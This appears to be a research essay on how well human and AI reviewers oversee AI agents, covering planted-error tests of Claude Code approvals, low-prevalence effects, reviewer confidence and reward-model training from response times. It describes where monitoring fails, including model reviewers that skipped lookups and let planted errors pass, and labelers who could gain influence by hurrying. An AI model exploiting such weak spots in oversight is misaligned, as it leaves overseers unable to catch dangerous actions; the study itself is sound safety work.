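If a company had used both checks, at least one of them would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed, a gap too large to be chance. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous than others to both the software and the people. Reviewers like these are therefore a weaker backstop to auto mode than their overall catch rate of 13.6 percent suggests.

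In all, 110 commands, about 10 percent, got past both. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies disclose a similar figure for their own research and development. They would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all their agents' activity and report the share that neither AI monitors nor staff identify.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

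### What the testers' misses can mean

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode is part of a product it sells and lets customers leave the agent running for longer, so the design deserves a close look. But the main finding is a simple count, and with 1,053 testers, chance could move it by only about two percentage points either way. The 13.6 percent result is poor, and only a serious flaw in the design could change that conclusion.

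It is harder to tell whether the testers were inattentive. Some may have read the command and not known it was dangerous. Others may have understood it and not cared, because the environment was not theirs and held nothing they could lose. A developer whose own files were at stake might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

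People do not forget what a dangerous command looks like in an afternoon, so the fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent within sessions points to fading attention. But even early in a session, before the study's prompts had had much time to wear them down, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Lack of knowledge, low stakes or habits from earlier work could each explain that.

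The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose at random when to plant the command. People who approve everything immediately get through more prompts, so they may be over-represented among those who reached 50 prompts.

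A planted error shows that a reviewer missed something, and response times can help explain why, but the post doesn't give them. If most of the approvals had come within a second, too soon to read the command, inattention would be the natural explanation. If testers who spent 20 seconds on the command had approved it just as often, lack of knowledge would be more likely.

Another way to find out is to show people the command again afterwards, on its own, and ask whether it is safe. Someone who now spots the danger had the knowledge but did not use it. Evans and colleagues did something close to this with their mammograms. The hospital's radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers in their daily work. When six of them later reviewed the same cases in a laboratory session, all six found the same seven of the 15, and at least one found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible,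 and most of the original misses were not due to a lack of skill. In a 36-person experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, programmers saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

Anthropic does not report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. After 50 prompts, the testers rejected about 5 percent of clearly dangerous commands. That is barely more than the 3 percent of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, according to the post's usage data. The comparison is rough because these are different people doing different work. But if the testers rejected harmless commands about as often as users reject prompts, their decisions after 50 prompts hardly depended on whether a command was dangerous.

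Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the rising approvals of AI-written code on GitHub, we can't distinguish habit from trust by the rate alone. The rate also fits poorly with the testers' results. If users caught only 13.6 percent of bad commands, as the testers did, and never rejected a good one, 22 percent of all commands would have to be bad to produce a 3 percent rejection rate (0.03 / 0.136 = 0.22), which seems far too many. Either users catch a larger share of bad commands than the testers did, or they reject many commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their mind about what they want.

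Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and they seldom have a reason like that to reject a routine command. The gap between 39 and 3 percent may therefore be due as much to what people are asked to approve as to how much attention they pay.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's findings, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

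None of these results are about careful reviewers. Anthropic reported in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the automatic check had missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted. (With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.) It conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August post still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

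### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with artificial baggage images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate was four times as high when 1 percent of the bags contained a target as when 50 percent did.

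Later studies have found the effect in many other settings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 15 cancers, or 30 percent, in daily work, where about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. In the laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, the miss rate for the same images was 12 percent. The two settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated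 when they believed a patient's health was at stake.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. This pattern resembles the shift in starting point in the drift-diffusion model. Small studies tended to find larger changes in how much evidence people wanted, so the published average may be too high.

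The effect is a problem for anyone who uses planted errors to measure performance. If one real action in 1,000 is dangerous and a company makes one in 20 a plant, its reviewers will come to expect danger far more often than they would from the real work alone. They will then miss a smaller share of the plants than they would of real dangerous actions if there were no plants. A hospital that had relied on the laboratory session would have estimated a miss rate of 12 percent when the real one was 30 percent.

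Frequent planted errors may also make people better at catching real ones, so the test may improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the regular displays, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

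The benefit did not carry over to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. By analogy, reviewers who see only planted deletions might become more alert to deletions but not to a command that sends private data to a stranger. Their score on the planted deletions would then overstate how well they catch other errors.

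Chen and Howe had less success. They added planted targets, which raised the overall share of targets from 4 to 44 percent, and told participants why. In two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell whether a target was present. In the first experiment, they also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds under the usual procedure. A company that introduces planted errors should therefore not compare its reviewers' response times before and after the change.

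Caruso and colleagues found that the shift against reporting targets was larger in studies that gave people feedback on whether they were right after every answer. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Summaries after a block of trials had no such effect, but that result comes from a single publication. A cautious approach would be to tell reviewers about the planted errors they missed, without telling them they were right after each ordinary approval.

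Keeping planted errors rare makes the measurement more realistic but slower. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day. If 1 percent of them are planted, it takes 50 working days to collect 100 results. If 10 percent are, it takes five days, but the reviewer sees far more dangerous requests than in normal work. Evans and colleagues kept the rate at about 1 percent by spreading 100 cases over nine months. Each of the 14 radiologists saw only about eight of them, so the researchers treated the whole practice as one observer.

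### How many plants does it take?

A perfect score on a few plants is weaker evidence than it seems. A reviewer with miss rate m catches all of n plants with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, and for all but very small n it comes to about

3 / n.

After 20 catches in a row, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15 percent by this rule. It takes 100 catches in a row to lower that limit to 3 percent, and 300 to lower it to 1 percent.

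A single miss is also weak evidence of inattention, since attentive people miss things. Suppose that attentive reviewers catch 80 percent of plants and inattentive ones 5 percent, and that we start out 80 percent sure that a particular reviewer is attentive. After one miss, the probability falls to

0.8 × 0.20 / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.46.

So one miss lowers the probability that the reviewer is attentive from 80 percent to roughly 50. A second miss in a row lowers it to 15 percent, and a third to 4 percent. One catch would have raised it from 80 to 98 percent, because an inattentive reviewer hardly ever catches anything. These figures assume that the reviewer is in the same state each time and that the planted errors are equally difficult.

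Planting one error per person is enough to measure a group, but it reveals very little about the group's makeup. The result of Anthropic's experiment is compatible with at least three very different sets of testers. The vendor could have told them apart only by planting a second command.

| How the 1,053 testers might differ | Expected to catch a single plant | Expected to catch both of two |
|---|---|---|
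| Everyone has the same 13.6% chance each time | 143 | 19 |
| About 11% are attentive (catch 80%), the rest are not (catch 5%) | 143 | about 80 |
| 13.6% catch every plant, the rest catch none | 143 | 143 |

The right response depends on which row describes the testers. In the first row, every tester is unreliable, so replacing some of them would achieve nothing. In the last row, a company could find the people who catch everything and have them do all the reviewing. With only one planted error per tester, the company could not tell whether such people exist.

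Five plants per reviewer are nearly enough to tell someone who catches 80 percent of them from someone who catches 5 percent. If passing requires at least two catches, 99 percent of these attentive reviewers will pass and 98 percent of the inattentive ones will fail. Telling a good reviewer from a slightly better one is much harder. Even with 100 plants, a measured catch rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is consistent with the large number of plants that Buser and colleagues needed to rank airport screeners.

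The spacing of planted errors also matters, because attention varies over time. Five errors planted in one afternoon test the reviewer's attention that afternoon, while five spread over six months give a better idea of the reviewer's usual attention but could easily miss a bad week.

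## Do confidence and ways of looking separate careful reviewers from careless ones?

Judging one reviewer takes many planted errors, so a signal that comes with every verdict would be useful, such as how sure the reviewer feels or where they looked. Dissanayake and colleagues tested several such signals in an October 2026 experiment on people overseeing a coding agent. Confidence was nearly useless, time spent was more informative, and the best signal was whether the person had produced evidence that exposed the fault.

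### Six tasks with a coding agent

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. The agent wrote the code, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before handing in a task, they had to get the code to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

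Each participant had two tasks with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. Visible failures made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. Code with a silent defect was wrong but passed the checks. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

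The researchers distinguish perceived, behavioral and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how people assess their own checking. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect.

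Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Lists each person in only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
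| Waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose with skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than the rest.

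A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from only six people.

### Confident and wrong

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where they missed a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the last three.

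Suppose a manager had accepted only work with a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Even if people had given such a rating every time they fixed a silent defect, only 28 of the 62 accepted answers (45 percent) would have been free of it. Among all answers, regardless of rating, 39 percent were free of it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed. They then resolved more of the silent defects (51 percent, up from 28), but their confidence showed no sign of becoming a better guide to whether they had succeeded.

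One participant explained that after running the test cases and the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." The participant felt confident but had no conviction about the code itself. They might well say the same thing tomorrow, so the judgment would pass a repetition test, even though it rested on checks that the code would pass with or without the defect. In laboratory tasks with moving dots, confident answers are more often right because the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence. A reviewer who sees only a passed check has the same evidence for good code and bad, so has no reason to feel less sure about the bad code.

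Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Participants saw a short function and an assertion that a language model had written for it, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and Murali excluded people who failed an attention check and answers that took less than 20 seconds, so most of the mistakes probably came from people who were paying attention.

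Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Programmers' average confidence was 4.25 when an assertion had a comment that described only part of what it required, and 3.99 when it had no comment. They were right 54 percent of the time with the incomplete comment and 63 percent without one, although that difference could be due to chance.

A new review screen had a similar effect in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They saw the usual record of the agent's steps for every question, and for half the questions they also saw a list of the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside each one the agent had apparently met. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with and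 without the list, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 with the list.

The check marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met also got a green mark. The sample is small, but a company that chose between the two screens by asking reviewers how confident they felt would have picked the new one, even though reviewers caught no more errors with it.

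*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports an even wider gap on one problem that people worked on with AI. Eighty percent were confident that they could prove their solution correct, but only 48 percent of solutions were correct. If both figures cover the same people, at least 32 percent were confident and wrong.

The thoroughness ratings in the coding experiment were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People also tended to rate themselves higher on tasks where they spent longer or ran more tests than usual. But people who generally rated themselves highly were not detectably more thorough than others. A rating of 4 is therefore stronger evidence of thoroughness from someone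 who usually answers 3 than from someone who always answers 4.

Even this signal may partly reflect hindsight. Participants gave the ratings after finishing, and simply knowing that they had found a defect could have made some of them feel thorough.

### Is the extra time for checking or for repairs?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference is weak evidence that careful people take longer, because the recorded time ran until they handed in the task and so included repairing any defect they found and testing the result. Two people who checked equally carefully would have had different times if only one of them happened to find the defect.

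According to the typing records, people went without typing for about 62 percent of the time on resolved tasks and 43 percent on missed ones. Multiplied by the average times, these shares are roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes. Most of the extra five minutes on resolved tasks was therefore spent not typing, which suggests that people did not use it mainly to write repairs. However, they could ask the agent to make a repair, so they may have spent some of this time waiting for its edits and reading them.

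A better test is to look at studies in which people only judged the work and did not have to repair it.

| Study | Task | Time when people caught the fault | Time when they missed it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Find and repair | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | +86% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Judge only | 123 seconds | 97 seconds | +27% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, usual record | Judge only | 271 seconds | 252 seconds | +8% |
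| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new screen | Judge only | 230 seconds | 234 seconds | −2% |

The gap is much smaller when there is nothing to repair, so repairs probably account for a good part of the five minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks were very different. The last two rows also come from only 24 wrong answers each, and those participants had a five-minute target that would have kept their times close together.

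Some of the remaining 27 percent may also be time people spent after they became suspicious. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming a doubt they already had. When the assertion was correct, the 86 programmers in the main study took about as long to reach the right verdict as the wrong one (103 and 108 seconds).

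A reviewer may take longer because they have found something, and making every reviewer wait would not have the same effect. Differences in difficulty can also hide the link between time and success. Participants in the coding experiment spent more time on the class-times task, where one person in 12 fixed the defect, than on the billing task, where nine did. To separate checking from repair, researchers would have to record when each person first noticed the fault and compare only the time before that.

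### Eyes, hearts and keyboards

Dissanayake and colleagues also compared 21 measures of typing and mouse movement. People paused longer in their typing when they resolved a silent defect, but typing speed, deletions and cursor speed did not differ. They may have used the pauses to read and think. Pauses would be much weaker evidence of careful review outside a laboratory, where a reviewer looking at a phone also stops typing.

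Smart glasses recorded participants' gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants averaged 147 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) per minute when they resolved the defect and 167 when they missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they resolved, so a rule based on the overall averages would have misclassified them. The researchers found no gaze measure that was reliable by itself.

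Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not separate resolved defects from missed ones either. They mostly changed over the session as people settled in. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reports that students' skin conductance was related to how well they programmed without AI, but not with it. That study was about writing programs, not reviewing them, but it gives reason to doubt that a sensor that works for ordinary programming will also work when people use AI.

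Even a clear difference in gaze can be hard to interpret. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code written entirely by people, some of it labelled as the work of an AI tool. The label made them look at the same code for up to 60 percent longer. The researchers had inserted faults but did not measure whether anyone found them. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt shown in the label, which 14 of them used in their review.

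People can also look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. One scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average growth. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

The same thing can happen with text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written scan reports and three minutes for each. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For 44 physicians it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75 percent noticed it. For the other 46 it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 22 percent noticed it. Some may have noticed the eye result but not thought it worth mentioning, since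 the task was to describe medical abnormalities. But the gap suggests that an absurd planted error can make reviewers look more observant than a plausible one would.

### Did the reviewer see the evidence?

A more direct question is whether the reviewer ever had the evidence that would expose the fault. In the coding experiment, researchers traced what participants did on each of the 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of them, so doing something extra revealed very little. In 23 of those 65, the extra work was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

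In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could reveal the defect, usually with a test aimed at a particular requirement. They misread the evidence in five of these cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and resolved the other 26. They resolved only two of the 36 cases without such evidence.

Lijo found an even sharper divide in *Counting the Bandages*, but the reviewers were separate sessions of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people. Each session checked a brief containing nine financial figures for three companies. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the software recorded every lookup. Some briefs contained one wrong figure.

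In the main comparison, 30 percent of the briefs had an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, every review included at least one lookup and no errors got through. When it gave a false rate of 3 percent, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and 9 of the 12 errors got through. A third version gave the same false rate but added a warning to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified, and 7 of the 12 errors still got through.

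| Reviewers | Corrected the fault after seeing exposing evidence | Corrected it without such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI models (Lijo) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 16 |
| People (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 26 of 35 | 2 of 36 |

In both experiments, reviewers who never obtained the evidence that exposed the fault almost never corrected it. Among reviewers who had the evidence, the programmers did worse than the model, but their task was also harder. They had to work out what a test result meant, whereas the model only had to compare a figure in the brief with the figure in the accounts. Lijo tested only one model, on errors inserted for the experiment, so its perfect score may not carry over to other models or to natural errors.

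A record of what a reviewer opened does not show why they skipped the rest. In the prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check came to 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3 percent, skipping the check would lose an average of only 18 minutes. The models that looked up nothing therefore made a reasonable choice based on false information. A person with the same record might have made the same choice, or might not have been paying attention.

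The record is also more useful for ruling out a proper check than for confirming one. If an agent's request shows only the first line of a script and the reviewer never expands it, the approval cannot rest on what the rest of the script does, unless the reviewer has seen it elsewhere. If the reviewer expands it, they may still miss the dangerous line, as the radiologists missed the gorilla. Identifying the line that would have exposed a fault also requires knowing where the fault is, so for real cases someone would have to decide in advance what a reviewer needs to see.

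### Asking for a reason

Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts can reveal whether they took in the content. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), workers on Mechanical Turk chose one of two labels for each example, rated their confidence and wrote a short explanation. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49 percent), mainly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied, even though all the workers had approval rates of at least 97 percent on earlier tasks. Accepted submissions took three minutes on average. The published averages imply that rejected ones took about 100 seconds, long enough to pass many minimum-time checks.

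Explanations are much less useful if people can give a stock phrase. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, where the software asked for a reason each time. In 43 percent of cases, the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. In another 38 percent, the log recorded that the doctor had selected no reason. Doctors typed their own explanation in fewer than one case in 200, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

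Many of these doctors may still have made the right decision. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. But they had to check the patients' records, because the stated reasons were of little use.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked the stock reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts against patients' records at primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. They chose overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode the largest share of alerts.

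| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 36% of patients had the monitoring |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 60% had a suitable adjustment or monitoring |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 81% had taken both drugs for long enough |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 88% had a possible reason in their notes |

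The reason clinicians chose most often was the least reliable. It was a promise about the future that they could make with one click, whereas someone could look up whether a patient had already tolerated two drugs. The last row doesn't show that a blank answer is better, because there the researchers used a more lenient test and accepted any plausible reason they found in the notes.

A useful reason therefore names something in the case that another person can check. If an agent asks to delete a folder, "looks safe" isn't a useful reason because it would fit any request. A reviewer would find it hard to write "Deletes only the build folder, which the next build recreates" without reading the request, and a colleague could compare that sentence with the command. A reviewer could still copy it from the agent's explanation or get it from a language model. The researchers who collected the Mechanical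 Turk labels disabled copying for this reason.

Sincere reasons can also show what a reviewer left unchecked. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One approved a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions made sense. That explanation is honest and fairly specific, but it is about the agent's plan, and a sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer.

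A reviewer can have a well-founded doubt and still not act on it. In the version of Lijo's experiment with the added warning, the reviewer described the 3 percent error rate as unverified but looked nothing up in 26 of the 40 reviews.

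## What does a fast choice mean when it trains a model?

A hasty choice in training data can influence how a model behaves for as long as people use it, whereas a hasty approval lets through one action. Developers train a chatbot using scores from a reward model, which is built to predict people's choices between answers. Several recent methods also give the reward model the time each choice took, on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. But careless clicks are also fast, so these methods can treat them as strong preferences.

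### What a plain choice leaves out

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. This model makes the same predictions about choices as the drift-diffusion model when the drift v is the difference in scores.

A single choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Many choices on the same pair would show more, because people choose the better answer more consistently when the difference is large. But developers usually collect only one or a few choices per pair, and even many choices barely distinguish one strong preference from another. If a labeler's caution a is 1, they choose the better answer 98.2 percent of the time when v is 2 and 99.8 percent of the time when v is 3. Their mean decision time changes much more, from 0.48 to 0.33 time units.

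*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to care about preference strength. First, if an AI system has to choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous, it matters how much better people find the good outcome. Second, strength helps a reward model generalise. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared those two. Developers could ask labelers how strong each preference is, but that takes extra work and the answers are noisy, whereas recording response times takes almost no effort.

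### Dividing choices by times

To estimate strength from choices and times, code a choice of the first answer as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean choice is tanh(av) and the mean decision time is (a / v) × tanh(av). Dividing one by the other cancels the tanh:

mean choice / mean time = v / a.

This works because the tally of evidence moves at an average rate v and must travel a distance a. Someone who reaches the same limit in half the time, on average, must have had evidence about twice as strong.

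When many people judge a single pair of answers, the formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* imply that an estimate from choices alone needs about 1.8 times as many judgments when v is 1, and about 34 times as many when v is 3, to be as precise as one that also uses response times. This assumes that the drift-diffusion model is exactly right and that everyone has the same preference.

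But the ratio estimates v / a, not v. A labeler who decides on half as much evidence appears to have preferences twice as strong. Reading time also lowers the ratio unless someone subtracts it. With a = 1 and v = 1, the ratio should be 1, but it falls to 0.60 if reading adds 0.5 time units and to 0.20 if reading adds 3. A pair of long answers would therefore look more evenly matched than a pair of short ones, just because it takes longer to read.

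### What careless clicks do to the ratio

Suppose again that a = 1 and v = 1. The mean choice and the mean time are both 0.76, so the ratio is 1. Now replace 20 percent of the answers with careless clicks that take 0.1 time units each. If these clicks are random, they average zero, and the ratio becomes

(0.8 × 0.76) / (0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97.

Random clicks do little harm because they shrink the mean choice and the mean time by nearly the same proportion. Slow random clicks would do more harm. If each took 1 time unit, the ratio of mean choice to mean time would fall to 0.75.

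It is much worse if the careless labelers always click the first answer. Their clicks then average +1 instead of zero.

| What the labelers do | Strength estimated from choices alone | Strength estimated from the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers carefully | 1 | 1 |
| 20% click at random | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 20% always click the first answer, which is the better one | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 20% always click the first answer, and neither is better (v = 0) | 0.20 | 0.24 |

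In the last row, the careless clicks create a preference that nobody has. Using response times makes this error slightly worse, although it nearly removes the effect of random clicks.

Showing each pair in random order largely solves this problem for averages. When the first answer is worse, the same clicks lower the estimated strength of preference for the better answer from 1 to 0.65. If both orders are equally common, the two errors nearly cancel and the overall ratio is again 0.97. But random order doesn't correct individual choices, and most pairs in a training set are judged only once or a few times.

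### A loss that tolerates bad time estimates

With one choice per pair, there is no mean time to divide by. A developer can instead train a second model to predict how long each pair should take, but its mistakes then carry over into the estimated strengths. *Preference Learning with Response Time* proposes a way to limit this damage. The reward model learns by minimising the average of

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

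where Y is the choice, T the time it took, t the predicted time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the strength, and r the strength the reward model is learning. The rough estimate can come from choices alone.

Say the true strength is 1 and the true mean time is 0.76, but the second model predicts 0.95. Simply dividing the mean choice by the predicted time gives 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80. If the rough first estimate was 0.9, the new method gives

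(0.76 − (0.76 − 0.95) × 0.9) / 0.95 = 0.98.

The remaining error is small because it depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate. If either the prediction or the estimate is exactly right, the remaining error is zero.

The researchers compared this loss with simple division and with learning from choices alone. They used artificial preferences in some tests and images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated pictures, in another. The new loss gave the most accurate strengths on the pictures and did consistently better with the artificial preferences. But none of the tests used human response times. Even for the pictures, the researchers treated an existing model's scores as the true preferences and used the drift-diffusion model to simulate both choices and times. The tests therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold,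 but they don't show whether people comparing AI answers satisfy those assumptions.

The loss is also robust only to errors in the predicted times. If 20 percent of labelers always click the first answer, and the second model correctly predicts the mean time of the whole group, the method returns 1.29, the same value as the ratio.

### When labelers want different things

The calculations so far assume that everyone has the same preference. Suppose instead that 70 percent of labelers mildly prefer answer A (v = 1) and 30 percent strongly prefer answer B (v = −3), all with a = 1. The average strength is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which slightly favors B. But A wins 62 percent of the choices, so an estimate from choices alone is 0.24 in favor of A. The ratio is even further off, at 0.37 in favor of A, because it effectively weights people by how long they take, and people with mild preferences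 take longer.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice based on how long it took. With a = 1, a choice made after 0.1 time units gets a weight of about 9, one after 0.5 units about 1, and one after 1 unit about 0.16. They prove that each labeler's weighted choices average out to that labeler's v. Averaging over all labelers therefore gives −0.2 in the example, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

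Whether −0.2 is the right answer is partly a moral question, because the method lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with mild ones. Echenique and colleagues defend this on utilitarian grounds. The method also gives more influence to anyone who clicks quickly, so a labeler who knew about it could gain influence by hurrying.

Careless clicks gain influence in the same way, because a method that weights single choices by their speed gives the most weight to the answers that are most likely to be careless. In the earlier example, v is 1 and 20 percent of labelers click the first answer after 0.1 time units. The method's estimate becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, compared with 1.29 for the ratio. If there is no true preference, the clicks still produce an estimate of 1.8, compared with 0.24 for the ratio. These figures assume that the labelers' caution is known, but it normally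 has to be estimated from the times. The ratio is less affected because it adds up all the times before dividing, and a few very short times hardly change the total.

In simulations, Echenique and colleagues found that estimates using response times kept improving as they added data, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value. They also tested their method on recorded response times from 98 people who had made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated how these people, on average, traded off the amount against the delay. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method using response times reached 0.998, and choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994.

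That is a real improvement, though there was little room to improve. Choosing between two sums of money also takes very little reading, whereas two chatbot answers may run to several hundred words each. The researchers also assume that all labelers are equally cautious, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

### Ranking choices with real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues make the weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences only within a group of similar choices, such as those one labeler made about texts of similar length. Within each group, their method uses only the order of the response times. A labeler who is always fast therefore gains no extra influence, and an extremely short time counts only as the shortest in its group.

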